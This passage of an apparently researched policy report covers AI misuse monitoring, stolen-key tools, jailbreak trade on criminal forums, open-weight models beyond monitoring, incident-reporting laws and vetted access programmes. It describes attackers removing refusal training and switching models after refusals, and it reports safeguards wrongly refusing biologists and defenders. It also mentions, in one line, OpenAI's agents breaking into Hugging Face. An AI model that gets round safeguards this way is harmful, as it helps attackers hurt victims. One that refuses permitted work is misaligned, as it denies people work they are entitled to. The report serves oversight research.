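Attackers trade this access on criminal forums. Bitsight, another security company, followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes one product Bitsight found, a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller claimed the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

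A stolen key mainly changes whose account sends the request, and the model can still refuse it, although Help Net Security writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training.

Jailbreaks remained the most common AI topic on the forums, and discussion of them grew by about three-quarters. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply. Forum members ranked models by how readily the models comply, and some removed the refusal training themselves. This evidence is particularly useful because providers could not get it from their own logs.

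But how often criminals discuss a tool is a weak measure of how much they use it. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same period, and Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels partly explain this. If criminals can discuss ransomware less in public while still using it, they can also discuss AI more without using it much more.

| Evidence | What it adds to providers' reports | What it misses |
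|---|---|---|
| Exposed attack servers | Every model a group uses, and victims who can confirm the attack | Groups that secure their servers |
| Decoy AI services | Attackers who have no account of their own | Whether the attack would have worked |
| Criminal forums | Trade in stolen keys and interest in open-weight models | Private channels and actual use |

These methods would help little in biology, because a scientist planning dangerous research has no reason to scan the internet for victims or advertise on a criminal forum.

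### Why monitoring ends when the weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account that the developer could ban, and leaves the developer no logs to review. The developer also can't install a new classifier on that person's computer or take the model back. Rao and colleagues report that one expert at a workshop organised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

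Hosting companies can still see some use of open-weight models. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people pay one of these companies to run them, and it could screen requests as a developer does. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't screen requests, or hijack someone else's server.

Critics can argue from this that monitoring is futile. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was only about five months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If attackers can get the same help from an unmonitored model a few months later, monitoring inconveniences legitimate users without preventing the harm.

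The main reply is that defenders can use those months. Suppose a new model can find a set of software flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months. After five months, an attacker with an open-weight model could exploit only about 18% of them. The delay also applies to each new generation of models. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February, a five-month lead means that closed models can handle cyber tasks about twice as long as those open-weight models can handle.

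This reply depends on defenders using the time well. The groups CrowdStrike studied exploited common weaknesses that their victims could already have fixed, so another five months might not have helped. The reply is also weaker in biology, where new vaccines and better screening can take years. AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how long a delay in biology would last.

Monitoring can also be useful after an open-weight model catches up with closed ones, because many attackers keep using the closed models. All four of CrowdStrike's groups used Claude even though DeepSeek's models were available. A provider that notices such a group can warn its victims, which nobody can do for an attack planned on a private machine. But since these groups mostly used older models, a ban might not hinder them much if they switched to an open-weight one. Monitoring is therefore better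 at delaying and exposing attackers than at permanently denying them an ability.

### Passing on a warning

The CyberCartel case shows why developers need to share what they find. When one model refused to help, the gang tried another, using Claude, SpaceX's Grok and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Straiker alerted Anthropic and SpaceX but was still trying to reach Moonshot when Tom's Hardware reported the case.

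In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement covered only one of the three developers whose models CyberCartel used.

Developers also can't share everything they know. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that activity logs may contain personal data, which a company can't always legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer can avoid some of these problems by sharing a jailbreak technique or the address of a malicious server instead of whole conversations. That would help another developer recognise the same attacker, but it might not reveal a project whose parts look harmless on their own.

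Cloud hosts and resellers often know more than the developer about who is using a model. One of the groups CrowdStrike reported on reached Anthropic's Claude through a Chinese proxy service. Rao and colleagues note that developers may not know how customers use their models unless the businesses that deploy the models monitor that use and report back. Legitimate cloud hosts have good reason to cooperate, unlike resellers that make their money by hiding their customers.

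Providers also sometimes refer cases to governments, but experts at the workshops were unsure where to report different kinds of problems. Rao and colleagues also cite research saying that no central body receives reports. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Several experts said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that public tracking depends heavily on news coverage.

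### When the law requires a report

Governments have begun to require some of this reporting. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

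| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
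| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring may never have to meet one. The code is meant to limit this problem by having companies look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news coverage and research.

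California's definition leaves out most of the misuse that providers have described. Misuse by a customer generally counts only if it causes actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing published about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign suggests harm on that scale. Anthropic's biology cases would not qualify either, because no one reported that the research had hurt anybody.

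The EU's definition is broader, and a large theft of personal data from European victims might count as serious harm to fundamental rights. But this definition also depends mainly on harm that has already happened. Monitoring is most valuable when it catches a dangerous project early, and in those cases the developer may have no legal duty to tell anyone. A rule that covered serious attempts would give governments earlier warning, but it would be harder to write because developers would have to report people whose intentions they can't establish, including scientists doing legitimate work.

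### Who checks the monitoring

The EU goes further than California in giving outsiders access. Its code of practice generally expects companies to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and to give such evaluators access after release. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to hire any.

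To learn what a company's monitoring of its users misses, an auditor would have to examine a sample of real traffic or plant test accounts among the customers. Testing the model alone would not show this. Examining real traffic raises the privacy problems that already limit information sharing. Test accounts avoid most of these problems because the auditor would read only its own conversations.

Rao and colleagues found that outside evaluations are often done only once, and that experts doubted whether companies' internal checks could be trusted. They also report that many organisations don't track violations of their own terms of service, and cite research that found little public information about how developers respond to violations or whether users can appeal. That information matters to people whom a filter has wrongly flagged and to anyone trying to judge the filter.

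These findings come from three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and a review of 87 papers. They are useful for identifying problems that practitioners recognise, but they don't show how common each one is. The claim about terms of service, for example, is based largely on participants' remarks. The review also stopped in June 2025, before the EU's code and California's law existed, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

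From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents that developers report. The reporting threshold is so high that the first summary could be empty. An empty summary would be reassuring about catastrophes, but readers would learn almost nothing about how much misuse developers had found or missed.

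## Giving vetted defenders and scientists more than the public gets

In a trusted access programme, a provider checks who defenders and scientists are, then gives them abilities it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such programmes for cyber defenders and for biologists.

### How a security team gets approved

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes three tiers.

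| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

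Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to show that it does this work, for example with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such proof can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent client work. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

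Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filters stay in place. No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass data destruction. On most products, an administrator must also turn on access for particular staff or projects, and a firm needs separate approval before using it to serve clients.

In return, members normally have to let Anthropic keep their prompts and replies, and people review the conversations that automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules, and it can remove members who serve customers without approval.

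### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that earlier restrictions had made honest security work harder. Teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme, but data theft, malware and unauthorised testing remained forbidden for everyone.

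OpenAI then released models adapted for security work. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber, available only to participants, could look for flaws in compiled software without its source code. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

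For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue switched off the system-level safeguards, which are the filters around the model. It left the model's refusal training in place, so Sol could still decline a request to test a live system. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* first says that Blue members get the models with "system-level safeguards", then that Blue removes them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* says only that Blue removes them, and OpenAI's announcement supports this.

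OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing login checks.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the filters changed the result by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals. Blue mattered much more in OpenAI's test of Astra on proof-of-concept exploits, where completion rose from 2.4% to 92%, so how much it helps depends heavily on the model and the task.

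These percentages measure how often a model responds, not how good its work is. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limit on steps. Red's model therefore responds much more often than Blue's but is not always more capable.

OpenAI has since narrowed what Blue covers. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these terms:

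| Models | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

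This change affects independent researchers most, because individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. On OpenAI's newest models, most of these researchers now face the same safeguards as the public. Most Blue members can no longer get the 92% that OpenAI measured for Astra. Anthropic gives individuals more, since Defense Access includes its restricted Mythos models.

### Choosing the users, or limiting the output

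At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that secure critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the project began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

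According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card, classifiers monitored these partners' traffic but did not block it. Preventing misuse therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing quickly if a partner, or someone using a partner's account, did something wrong.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standard programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline. The three tiers arrived in October. In the meantime, Anthropic tried giving customers the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but doesn't let the customer ask Mythos to write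 an exploit.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which security companies such as CrowdStrike can use OpenAI's cyber models in their products and services, but can't transfer that access to their clients. Safeguards can include logs and an agreed scope for each test.

Limiting the output reduces the damage if a customer is dishonest. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who has stolen someone else's code, so the provider needs a way to check who owns the code it scans. This approach also doesn't suit researchers who need to ask their own questions.

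### Access for biologists

OpenAI gives biologists access to its models through several routes. One, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use its general models for legitimate life science. Another gives access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life science. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that only qualified US customers could use it. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by June OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an enterprise account. A separate biodefence programme serves government and allied partners.

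OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists troubleshooting laboratory experiments among the model's uses. In threat models for biological weapons, this kind of help is a possible way past a bottleneck, so a vetting mistake could matter more here than with a model that only summarises papers.

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models. It also said projects in a grant programme for rare diseases might be eligible for exemptions from its biology classifiers. By November, life scientists could apply for its newest restricted model through a separate verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

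### What mistaken refusals cost

Security staff need help most urgently during an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during their incident, and that Blue would fix this gap. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had broken into, was apparently refused tools that might have helped it respond. Goller's comment doesn't establish how much this delayed the response.

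Quick approval can limit the damage when safeguards block a defender. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved for access within three hours. The newsletter calls the block "the right call" but suggests that early approvals favoured people with public work, such as published research or named flaws, so a less visible defender might wait longer. Even three hours could be too slow in a live attack. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's threat report took over a company's cloud systems in about that time, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

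Biologists complained that Fable 5 refused even elementary questions. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that the model's safeguards would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also objected that Anthropic justified these restrictions with tests that outsiders couldn't inspect. A public Anthropic biology benchmark seemed carelessly made, because one question asked which human organ a dataset came from when the genes were from mice. This is a reason to want outside review, but the benchmark wasn't one of the biosecurity tests, which the biologist hadn't seen.

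Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It changed them in August and reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions in its own testing. It expected the biggest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, while professional biology remained restricted. The change answers the complaint about elementary questions if users see a similar reduction, but it does not answer the complaint about unseen tests.

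The safeguards may hinder most other scientific work only slightly. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Average scores can be this close even if the safeguards greatly affect the few people, such as virologists, who may run into them every day.

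A provider can also reduce mistaken refusals by changing its rules. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because the company now lets the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. So the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifiers became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. When a provider loosens a rule like this, fewer defenders need special approval.

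### Keeping logs without reading private work

Trusted access relies on monitoring, but hospitals, banks and law firms may have promised their own clients that nobody else will keep their data. Such customers often want zero data retention, which leaves the provider with no history to review.

Anthropic responded by requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI proposed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it is meant to work:

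1. The customer's prompts and replies stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related interactions.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives a category and a severity rating, but its staff can't read the conversations.
4. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share evidence, for instance to appeal.

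OpenAI now requires this system for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

Private Safety Processing would let stateful monitors work on traffic they currently can't examine. Its fourth step is weak because it depends on the customer's cooperation. Most flags for rare misuse are false alarms, and a reviewer would usually need the conversation to tell which ones are real. A customer whose stolen key is being used has good reason to help, but a customer who is responsible for the misuse can refuse to share anything. OpenAI would then have to decide using only a category and a severity rating.

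Anthropic is building a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and has relaxed its retention rule in the meantime. In April, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention from the cyber programme. By July, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* let API customers join through a separate workspace with retention switched on. Organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now keep zero retention throughout the programme.

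Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, can't yet support the human review of flags that the programme normally requires, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from retention. Customers who would accept the logging have to apply through another service.

### How strong is the case for vetting?

Suppose a programme admits *N* honest users, each of whom benefits by *v* on average. *M* dishonest people also apply, a share *q* of them get through, and each of those can do extra harm *H*. The programme is worthwhile if

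*N* × *v* > *M* × *q* × *H*

Suppose a programme has 10,000 honest members, and five dishonest people apply, each with a 20% chance of being admitted. The provider should expect to admit one attacker. The programme then does more good than harm if that attacker's extra harm is less than 10,000 times the average member's benefit. A provider might therefore be stricter in biology, where fewer people need the restricted abilities and one mistake could be far worse.

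Vetting can keep *q* low. It establishes who people are and what work they do, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stick to authorised projects. Anthropic also asks organisations to attest that they have certain security controls, but an attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection.

A criminal can also take over an approved account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires API keys to expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys from 15 December. In one case Anthropic published, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time by two-thirds or more, but attackers can still do a lot in a week.

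Both companies forbid members to resell access or pass it on. But on Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, which can include people with no security role.

The requirements may also shut out people with good reasons to apply. Certifications and formal security programmes cost money that a small laboratory or a firm in a poorer country may not have. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic says in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could lead Anthropic to turn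 down an honest applicant because of its government. Neither company's cyber help page gives approval rates by country or organisation size, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

Access can also change with US policy. After the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could apparently still use Mythos Preview, while Anthropic halted the wider release of Mythos 5. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model for its defence could lose access through no fault of its own.

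No public study measures whether trusted access reduces misuse. The evidence for its benefits is also thin. OpenAI quotes the security company SpecterOps as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts, but this is a testimonial from a customer OpenAI chose. OpenAI also credits the model with finding more than 400 serious flaws in an operating system kernel, but OpenAI was using the model itself, so this doesn't show what outside members achieve.

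A provider could roughly estimate *q* by having testers apply under false identities and counting how many get approved. It would learn more this way than by comparing known misuse among vetted and ordinary users, which would be misleading because the two groups face different filters and levels of monitoring. To measure the benefit of access, a provider that can't admit all eligible defenders at once could choose at random whom to admit first, then compare how many flaws each group fixes while the second group waits.
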